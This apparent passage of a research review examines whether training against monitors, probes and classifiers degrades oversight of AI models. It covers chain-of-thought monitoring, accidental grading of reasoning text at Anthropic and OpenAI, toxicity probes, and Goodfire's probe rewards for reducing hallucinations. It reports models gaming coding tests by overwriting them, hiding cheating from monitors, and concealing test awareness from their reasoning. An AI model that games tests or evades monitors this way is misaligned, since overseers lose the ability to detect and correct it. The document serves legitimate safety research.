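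Without any penalty, the model cheated more as training went on. It wrote openly about its plans, and by the middle of training the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. In the other run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. That model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

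Both halves of Yudkowsky's prediction therefore came true in the same run. Early in training, the penalty yielded more genuine solutions without more cheating. The trouble came later, and Baker and colleagues point out that a developer with a general measure of cheating could stop training before then. Baker and colleagues had such a measure only because they had built the tasks to make cheating easy to recognise.

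They also tried using the monitor to filter the trained models' attempts at a task, sampling up to 32 until the monitor accepted one. For the model trained without the penalty, the rate of accepted cheating stayed low throughout, but by the middle of training the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts. The filter made almost no difference for the penalised model, whose rate of accepted cheating rose quickly after about a quarter of training. So the monitor stayed useful when the developers kept it out of training, though it left many tasks without an answer.

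The experiment's oversight was weak because the monitor had no access to the model's actions and simple cheating needs little written reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheating to be harder without written reasoning. The monitor also stayed fixed while the model changed, like a frozen probe. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considered this the central lesson and warned specifically against training on a fixed monitor.

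### From a finding to a rule

OpenAI advised only against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought of frontier models, and only until researchers understand the effects better. Developers who follow this advice might have to accept somewhat worse or more expensive models, a drawback that Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this advice into a general prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He describes a model that produces an output X by a method M, which people examine with a technique T. He argues that developers may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how they find out when the model is misbehaving. His rule covers probes and sparse autoencoders as well as reasoning text, although OpenAI had tested only reasoning text.

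Mowshowitz also extends the rule to indirect pressure. He argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one pushes training slightly towards behaviour the monitor misses. For example, when OpenAI repaired faulty tasks, it removed the opportunities for cheating that the monitor had found and left the others in place. Baker and colleagues raised this concern about their own work, though they had seen no evidence of the effect.

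Taken literally, the extended rule would stop a developer from acting on a monitor's warning, which defeats the purpose of having a monitor. Mowshowitz's own wording is more flexible in places, and he describes the pressure a monitor can exert as "precious", something to use wisely. Developers therefore need to know how much pressure makes a monitor unreliable, and the 2025 experiment provides an answer for only one monitor and one kind of task.

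A check can still fail when developers obey the rule. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably avoid optimising against the chain of thought, but worried that people saw this as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text without being trained to.

### How far the result applies to activations

Baker and colleagues compare monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is text, with monitoring its activations. Text uses roughly the same language in every model, so one model can monitor another with only a prompt. Activations may encode the same concept differently in every newly trained model, but they contain all the information involved in the model's reasoning, while the text may leave out important parts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Mythos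 Preview. In about 29 percent of behavioural test transcripts, interpretability tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but had not written so.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to both, because it requires only an imperfect detector and some way for training to change the detector's reading without changing the behaviour, as in the toy example with two numbers. Later studies that deliberately trained models against monitors also found misbehaviour that continued after detection failed. These include *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises*, which covers monitors of reasoning text, and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which covers detectors that read activations.

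Lost information may be easier to recover from activations than from a chain of thought. Baker and colleagues distinguish text that no longer contains the relevant information from text that contains it in a form the monitor can't read. A better monitor helps only in the second case. A model can carry out a plan without writing it down, but any computation it needs in order to act must appear somewhere in its activations. A retrained probe may therefore find the information again, as fresh probes did after the training by Libon and colleagues. Activations have this advantage in principle, but using it depends on researchers knowing where and how to look.

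Another difference is that OpenAI's monitor affected training only through the reward, with no gradient flowing through the monitor itself. Probes held up better as rewards in the comparison by Fel and colleagues, but OpenAI's result shows that using a monitor as a reward can also fail. This may have happened because editing a test takes little reasoning, so the model could easily do it without revealing it in the chain of thought. If so, a probe for something the model needs in order to misbehave should stay reliable for longer than a monitor of remarks the model can leave out, but the chain-of-thought experiment cannot confirm that.

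### Accidental training on reasoning text

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally used models' reasoning text when calculating rewards. This can happen when the grader, the program or model that scores responses, can see the chain of thought and lowers a response's score because of what the reasoning contains.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed Anthropic's early cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed another error in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview. This error exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent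 of training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In August Anthropic published new estimates of the share of episodes in which the reasoning had leaked and the model had trained on the result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes them:

| Model | Affected training episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
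| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost every source of leakage, but then found more. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company regards the 2.7 percent figure as a lower bound and aims to bring leakage below 0.1 percent with new controls.

The leaks' effect on the models is less certain than the leaks themselves. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that in April Anthropic did not know how large the effect was, but acknowledged that the error might have affected Mythos Preview's opaque reasoning and its ability to keep secrets. According to Mowshowitz's summary, by August the company believed that the leak had made that model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden side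 task while a monitor tries to catch it. Anthropic found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had earlier guessed that the accidents were not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt thought a more important reason was that Claude does not clearly separate its reasoning from its output, and sometimes thinks in the output. Training meant to improve the output would then also affect the reasoning.

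Redwood's main complaint was about Anthropic's procedures. It estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error within a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. That error affected 8 percent of episodes, so the chance of drawing 100 clean examples is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had only about a 1 percent chance of catching the earlier, much rarer error. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning text and checks whether the grader's score changes.

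In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. But OpenAI later built a system to detect reasoning text in graders' input, ran it on past training, and found that several of its models had the same problem. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings, and Redwood assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

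The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's rewards. A general score of how well a monitor could predict behaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning text, usually on more samples than the accidents had affected, and saw no substantial changes in the properties it studied.

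Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the harm was probably small. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused, but still worried about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the general score stayed the same. Those attempts would make up 0.0015 percent of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in multiplication). If training covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed it might, that share would still amount to 150 million tokens. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3 percent that the error had suppressed statements of this kind.

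Even then, the reasoning might reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. Developers would mainly have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals. The reviewer also noted that the evidence would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, because parts of it depend on information the company has not published.

The percentages from the two companies are a poor guide to how much pressure each model received, because the pressure depends on how much the reasoning changes the score as well as on how many episodes the error affected. In the 2025 experiment, the monitor's verdict could determine whether an attempt earned the reward. But a grader with access to the reasoning may give it almost no weight.

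### When developers train only on outputs

Mowshowitz's rule rests on the assumption that training on a model's output doesn't affect the method that produces it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, shows that this can be false even when no grader sees the reasoning.

The paper identifies two causes. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so reinforcement learning that rewards the output also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. If bland reasoning leads to an acceptable output 90 percent of the time and candid reasoning only 60 percent, training will favour bland reasoning, even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

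*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an earlier research note by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), found the effect in small artificial tasks. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way, it also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. Rohin Shah commented that the cheating needed little or no reasoning and that the model was trained on a single task, so it could have learned a very specific habit. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in commercial models.

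Other ordinary parts of training may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its output. *Preliminary investigation*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Golechha, Black and Bloom, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks, one of them with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reasoning matched the output only in the run without the penalty. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference.

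The ICLR paper also introduces two mitigations, one for each cause. Compared with ordinary training, they allowed gains in either monitorability or task performance without a loss in the other. This suggests that keeping the monitor out of the reward is not enough to protect a check, and that developers can also help protect it by changing how training assigns credit.

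## Penalising what a classifier finds inside the model: demographic traits and toxicity

Researchers were training networks on explanations and classifier readings years before anyone proposed a rule against it. Some of the early work dealt with shortcuts, where a network gives the right answers in training for a reason that fails elsewhere. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) created a shortcut in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding a small grey square to a corner of every image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent on the test. The same network scored 96 percent when it was trained and tested on ordinary images.

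Their remedy was to penalise the network for using the square. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one image is

L = −log p(y) + λ · Σ (A · ∂S/∂x)²

The first term rewards a high probability p(y) for the correct digit y. In the penalty, x is the brightness of a pixel, S is the sum of the log probabilities of all ten digits, and the derivative measures how much S changes as x changes. A is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and the sum runs over all pixels. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

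*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) reports that, with the squares marked, the network recovered the accuracy it had on ordinary images. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the shortcut fails on the test images and the accuracy score does not depend on the explanation.

Unlike a pixel's position, the direction that encodes a concept inside a network can change during training. Fel and colleagues found this when they applied a similar penalty to a bird classifier whose training photos always showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. When they penalised reliance on the direction that encoded the background, the network began to encode the background along a different direction. They then recomputed the direction every 100 training steps. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose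 from 51.6 percent without a penalty to between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty.

### Hiding demographic traits from a classifier

Text often reveals its author's race, gender or age, which a system that makes decisions about people should usually ignore. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a popular way of removing such information from a network. They used the two harmless tasks of judging whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They balanced every dataset, so a random guess at a trait would be right half the time.

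A network called an encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a small classifier used that list to do the task. Neither task required the author's race. Even so, after ordinary training on the sentiment task, another classifier could identify race from the encoder's output with 64.5 percent accuracy. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on dialect and location.)

Adversarial training adds an opponent, called the adversary, which tries to guess the trait from the encoder's output. Each round of training works as follows:

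1. The encoder reads a tweet and produces its list of numbers.
2. The task classifier predicts the sentiment from this list, and the adversary predicts the author's race.
3. Training updates each of the two classifiers to make its own prediction more accurate.
4. Training updates the encoder to help the task classifier and hinder the adversary. To do this, it reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before the gradient reaches the encoder.

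The encoder therefore minimises the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. The adversary keeps learning as the encoder changes, so it is more like a continuously updated probe than a frozen one.

Adversarial training left some information about race in the encoder's output. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0 percent, no better than guessing. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its output, using the same data, the new classifier reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other combinations of task and trait gave similar results, with the adversary near 50 percent and a new classifier well above it.

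| Task and trait | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarially trained encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but the adversary's score didn't show how much remained. Elazar and Goldberg were surprised by the gap between the adversary's score and those of the new classifiers, and could explain only part of it. The tweets for which the new classifiers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words, which the encoder had seen too seldom in training to neutralise. The adversary may also have been at a disadvantage because the encoder's output changed after every update, whereas the new classifiers were trained on a fixed encoder.

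Making the adversary stronger helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once cut the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8 percent, but using two raised it to 57.4 percent. With ten, the network could not learn its main task. Periodically restarting the adversary from scratch did not help.

The new classifier can also mislead. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the age and gender experiments, then tested the classifiers on text from other sources. After adversarial training, accuracy for gender was 53.7 percent on unseen authors from the original collection, 52.6 and 50.7 percent on two other sets of tweets, and no better than guessing on blogs and hotel reviews. Results for age were similar, except that accuracy on blogs reached 55.1 percent. Even without adversarial training,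 the encoder revealed almost nothing about authors from other sources.

Much of the apparent leak of age and gender therefore came from patterns specific to one collection, such as a word that happened to be common among its older authors. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Their result means that anyone who refits a detector after training should also test it on data from a different source.

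### Two ways to train against a toxicity probe

In October 2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* studied a similar question in a language model. Wehner and Fritz used a version of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B without safety training. When they asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, 22 or 23 percent of its replies were toxic.

To build a probe, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over each reply and fitted a linear classifier to 500 replies. The toxicity labels came from an existing text-only classifier, so the probe learned to predict that classifier's labels from the model's activations. The same text classifier later measured how toxic the trained models were.

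Wehner and Fritz put the probe into two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate given texts by making each next word more probable. They had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered comments without picking up their tone, so they trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added a penalty:

L = −log p(x) + λ · s(h)

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to comment x, and s(h) is the probability of toxicity the probe assigns to activations h. The probe stayed frozen, and the gradient flowed through it into the model.

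Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each prompt, the untrained model wrote five replies. The probe scored them, and the replies with the lowest and highest scores became the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. The loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π₀ is the probability of a reply before training, and π is its current probability. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to sort the replies before training, so no gradient passes through it. For comparison, they also ran DPO on pairs that the text classifier had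 sorted.

The table gives the AUROC, measured after training, for three kinds of probe: the ones used in training, two held-out probes fitted to other replies from the untrained model, and two retrained probes fitted to the changed model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
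| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO reduced toxicity with either kind of label. Supervised training on toxic comments made the model more toxic, and the probe penalty prevented little of the increase. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the penalty's apparent benefit is three replies, which could easily be chance. The text classifier's lead over the probe in DPO could easily be chance too. That comparison also favours the text classifier, because the same classifier chose the training pairs and judged the result.

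The probes remained accurate in every run that used them for training. Under the supervised penalty, the AUROC of a single training probe was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and retraining made up the difference. Detection worsened most in the DPO run that used no probe.

### Why the probes survived

Wehner and Fritz speculate that DPO preserved the probes because the model had to learn the difference between replies that the probe had scored high and low, which would favour keeping the features that the probe reads. They also speculate that in supervised training, by contrast, the gradient through the probe offers a direct way to lower its score by shifting the activations.

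Later evidence supports their account of the penalty. In a longer run of their harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues let gradients pass through the probe for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, worse than guessing, while refitted linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The damage in the toxicity study was much milder, but its training data conflicted with the penalty. The supervised loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic words, which is easier if it represents toxicity, and the penalty discouraged that representation. Increasing λ from 1 to as much as 1,000 did not reliably reduce toxicity.

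The high AUROC may also hide a practical problem. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered all the scores but mostly kept their order, and AUROC measures only the order. Suppose toxic replies score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3 before training, and 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. The AUROC is perfect both times, but a detection threshold of 0.5 would now miss every toxic reply. The developer would have to choose a new threshold, but might not need to fit a new probe.

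The explanation for DPO is less convincing. Pairs sorted by the text classifier also require the model to distinguish toxic from harmless replies, so training on them should similarly encourage it to preserve the relevant features. And when Fel and colleagues ran DPO on pairs chosen by a text-only judge, the AUROC of their original harmfulness probe hardly changed, going from 0.87 before training to 0.86 on one model and 0.87 on another.

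The results might conflict because the tests differed. Fel and colleagues passed the same prewritten answers through each trained model, while Wehner and Fritz appear to have tested their probes on the trained models' own replies. After DPO with the text classifier, few of those replies were toxic, and those few may have been borderline. The low score of 0.770 could therefore reflect a harder test with fewer toxic examples rather than a loss of information inside the model. A simpler explanation for the probe-based DPO result is that training never had a direct gradient for changing the probe's output.

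Using ten probes instead of one gave mixed results. The probes' directions were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). In DPO, averaging the probes' scores raised the AUROC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994. Supervised training, which rotated the penalty among the probes, showed no such gain. Neither method produced a less toxic model than a single probe did. Wehner and Fritz concluded that a developer who can retrain probes has little need for an ensemble.

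Their held-out probes were also a fairly weak check. They read the same layer as the training probes and used examples from the same source, labelled by the same text classifier. A change that made one probe misclassify could therefore do the same to the others.

### What a retrained probe can show

If a retrained probe works, the concept is still readable in the model's activations, so the developer can replace the damaged probe and keep monitoring. Retraining requires examples with reliable labels from a source other than the damaged probe. A text classifier can supply these labels for toxicity, but nothing comparable exists for deception that leaves no trace in the text, which is where a developer would need the probe most.

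A working probe also does not show what changed in the model. The model may have stopped producing toxic replies internally, or it may still begin to produce them and then suppress them before they reach the output. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell which happened in their DPO runs.

Ordinary DPO can reduce a model's toxic output while leaving the mechanism that produces it in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model in which certain neurons push the output towards toxic words. After DPO the model wrote less toxic text, but the weights of these neurons had barely changed, and activating them could still produce toxicity. The reduction came from very small changes across the whole network. The paper proposed that these changes worked by making the toxic neurons less active, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024)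 found that this accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction, depending on the model, and that most of it came from elsewhere in the network.

A model may also have a good reason to keep representing toxicity. To summarise a harassment report, for example, it has to recognise an insult without repeating it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, raised a toxicity probe's score and which determined the next word. They then deleted the features that did only one of these.

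| Features deleted | Toxicity probe score | Prompts where the next word changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those serving only the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those serving only the next word | 101.8 | 100% |

A toxicity probe can thus draw much of its signal from features that have no effect on the next word. Some features served both purposes, however, and deleting them lowered the probe's score and changed the next word in 38 percent of prompts. The separation between the two kinds of features was weaker for truthfulness than for toxicity. Still, the experiment suggests how a penalty can lower a probe's score without changing what the model writes. A probe that still works after training may also be detecting the model's recognition of toxicity when the model is not about to write a toxic reply.

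Testers can learn more by trying to bring the old behaviour back, for example by writing the opening words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Fel and colleagues did this with harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The score of a model trained with DPO rose from 0.25 without such an opening to 0.55 with one. The score of a model trained with gradients through a continuously updated probe rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. The probe penalty therefore seems to have changed more than the model's habit of starting with a refusal. But this kind of training can also produce disrupted text, so the low score does not show that the model lost only its harmful behaviour.

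Another method is to delete the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, reports that this raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed it by at most 0.07 in models trained with continuously updated probes. The small change is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models hardly ever refused explicitly even before the deletion, so there was little refusal behaviour to remove.

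### Small models and a simple concept

The toxicity study is a favourable case for retraining. Toxicity is visible in the text and easy to label, and the model had only a billion parameters. A larger model might represent a concept more clearly, which would help a new probe, but it might also have more ways to encode the concept that a linear probe cannot detect. Training was also short, with a single pass through 10,000 comments in the supervised runs.

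Libon and colleagues extended the approach to a larger model and a harder concept by training Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, against continuously updated probes for dishonesty. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type, and the answers stayed coherent. New linear probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

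This makes it less likely that the toxicity result depended on a tiny model or an obvious concept. However, the examples used to fit and test these probes came from models told to deceive. A model that deceives without being told to might represent its deception differently, and these probes could then miss it both before and after training.

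## Rewarding a model with its own features to reduce hallucinations

Developers can also use a probe to reward behaviour they want. In February 2026 Goodfire did this to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* reports the results for Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion parameters.

Hallucinations are hard to train away because checking facts is slow. A program can test a piece of code quickly, but checking a biography means looking up every name and date. A second language model with web search can do this, but the expense adds up over the millions of responses in a reinforcement learning run. Goodfire ran the fact-checking once, trained probes to predict the results from Gemma's activations, and then used the probes as a less expensive substitute.

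This works only if Gemma's activations contain information about whether a claim is true and Gemma doesn't use that information when it writes. Goodfire suggests several reasons this might happen, including that a model also has to be able to write fiction and that ordinary training may reward a fluent, confident answer whether or not it is right.

### From fact-checking to a reward

The team took about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history from LongFact++, a dataset built by other researchers, and had Gemma write four detailed answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It examined almost 5 million claims, about 65 per answer, and found support for 65 percent of them. It labelled 23 percent as unsupported, which the team counted as hallucinations, and left the rest undecided.

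For each of the 1.1 million unsupported claims, the team told Gemma that a grader had flagged it and asked the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma was worse at corrections, which have to supply the right fact, than at retractions, which only have to withdraw the wrong one. Gemini judged that 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error and 69 percent of the retractions withdrew it.

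The team used all these labels to train four probes. One locates claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. A third grades Gemma's corrections of flagged claims, and the fourth grades its retractions. The team calls both kinds of response interventions. All four probes are small networks rather than weighted sums, because whether a claim is true depends on the words around it.

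Each round of reinforcement learning then works as follows:

1. Gemma answers a batch of questions, and the first two probes flag claims that they rate at least 70 percent likely to be hallucinations.
2. Gemma writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim, in a separate context.
3. A copy of the original Gemma checks that each intervention is readable and specific. Those that fail earn zero or slightly less.
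4. The correction or retraction probe estimates the probability that the intervention resolved the error, and this estimate becomes the reward.
5. Training makes the interventions that scored above average for their claim more probable.

Maintaining a claim earned no reward. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the team multiplied retraction scores by 0.65. If the probes score a correction and a retraction at 0.8 each, the correction earns 0.8 and the retraction 0.52. A further adjustment kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60:40.

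The hallucination detector selects the claims that Gemma must reconsider, but it is not part of this reward. Training rewards only the repair of those claims and does not penalize Gemma for having written them.

In one typical repair, Gemma cited a 2018 materials science paper that does not exist, then wrote that it was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check. A less successful repair concerned *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends. Gemma invented details about the parties, then wrote in its retraction that the case itself did not seem to exist.

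### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

The two reward probes never read the model in training. To score an intervention, the team feeds its text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and runs the probe on the copy's activations. The probe's score is therefore

r(y) = g(f₀(y))

where y is the text (including the answer it responds to), f₀ is the frozen copy and g is the probe. Neither f₀ nor g changes during training, so the model can raise its score only by writing something different. If it came to represent the same text in another way, the score would stay the same.

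Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, expects training with a gradient through the probe to fail almost at once. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described two safeguards: no gradient passes through the probe, and the probe reads a different model from the one being trained.

Later experiments suggest that the first defence, passing no gradient through the reading, provides most of the protection, at least in short runs. Fel and colleagues trained two models to be less harmful, each in two versions. One version took the reward from a frozen copy and the other took it from the model in training, and neither passed a gradient through the reading. The original harmfulness probe ended with the same AUROC in both versions, 0.84 on one model and 0.85 on the other, compared with 0.87 before training.

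But blocking the gradient is not always enough. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They penalized the model when a probe on its own activations detected cheating. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Later its activations changed too, so that the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given on the original model's activations. This second change would not have raised the model's reward if the probe had read a frozen copy instead, which is a good reason to accept the extra compute that a copy requires. Wong and colleagues repeated each setting ten times, while Fel and colleagues ran theirs once.

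### Where the 58 percent comes from

Goodfire's main result, a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations, is for the trained model running with its probes, not the model alone. As Gemma writes an answer, the first two probes flag doubtful claims. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 interventions, and a majority vote among them determines whether to correct or retract the claim. The matching reward probe then picks the best intervention of that kind, which usually starts with words like "actually, let me check that". The system leaves the flagged claim in the text and inserts the intervention after it, and Gemma continues from there.

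The team tested this on 999 new questions, with Gemini again as the judge. The table gives per-answer averages over three runs, calculated from the detailed results in *Features as Rewards*. The third column subtracts the false claims that interventions resolved and adds the true claims that they wrongly changed.

| Setting | False claims written | Errors left after interventions | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
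| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – | – |
| Original Gemma, interventions in the text | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | – | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, interventions kept out of the text | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, interventions in the text | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained Gemma, best of 32 in the text | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training reduced the false claims in Gemma's unaided answers from 17.5 to 15.8, which accounts for 10 of the 58 points. Placing interventions in the text lowered the number to 9.6, for another 35 points. The interventions then resolved 3.1 of those false claims but also changed 0.9 true ones, and the net gain accounts for the last 13 points.

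Placing interventions in the text achieves most of its effect without training. The original Gemma gained about 25 points this way, according to Goodfire's post on *Features as Rewards*. An early repair stops Gemma from building further claims on a mistake, and the correction may also make the rest of its answer more cautious. Some of the drop in hallucinations may reflect fewer claims, since answers with interventions contained about 59 instead of 64.

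Choosing the best of 32 interventions added only about one point. The fairest measure of training's effect is therefore the gap between the original model's 31 percent and the trained model's 57 percent, with the same monitor and a single intervention each time. Much of this gain came from better repairs. When the interventions stayed out of the text, one attempt resolved 52 percent of detected hallucinations after training, up from 17 percent before. The original Gemma reached only 34 percent even when the reward probes were used to select from 256 attempts.

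Goodfire also tried supervised fine-tuning on the interventions it had collected for the reward probes. In a single run, this reduced hallucinations by 39 percent with interventions in the text and 10 percent without them, but the model's unaided answers contained as many hallucinations as before. Reinforcement learning therefore provided a benefit beyond imitating the same data.

Training also made Gemma too willing to back down. About 15 percent of the claims the monitor flags are true. The original Gemma stood by 29 to 44 percent of these, depending on the run, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a correct one. It currently backs down from about one true claim per answer, and a monitor with more false alarms would do more damage.

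### Side effects and cost

A model can reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims, but the trained Gemma, working alone, made as many claims per answer as the original. On ten standard benchmarks, nine scores moved by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire measured the original Gemma at 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8, and suspects that differences in prompting and answer extraction caused the gap. The MATH result is therefore weak evidence that training preserved the model's mathematical ability, since a test that misses most correct answers could also miss a decline.

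Gemini, instructed to consider accuracy among other things, compared unaided answers from the two models and preferred the trained model's in 50.9 percent of cases. This suggests that the answers did not get worse in style or completeness, and that a 10 percent drop in false claims is too small to affect an overall preference even with that instruction.

Interventions derailed about 3 percent of answers. In one, Gemma corrected a detail about a real legal case, wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

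Goodfire estimates that using Gemini to grade every intervention in the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 in search fees, at 3.5 cents for each of 32,768 interventions per step. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,800, which is 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions. At the same price per request, the labeling would have cost nearly $60,000, which reduces the saving on a single run to roughly sixfold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

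### Whether the probes still worked

After training, the team ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. If the probes still work, a developer doesn't need to keep the frozen copy after training. The interventions the probes selected from these activations resolved 55.3 percent of detected hallucinations, compared with 55.5 percent when the probes read the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations.

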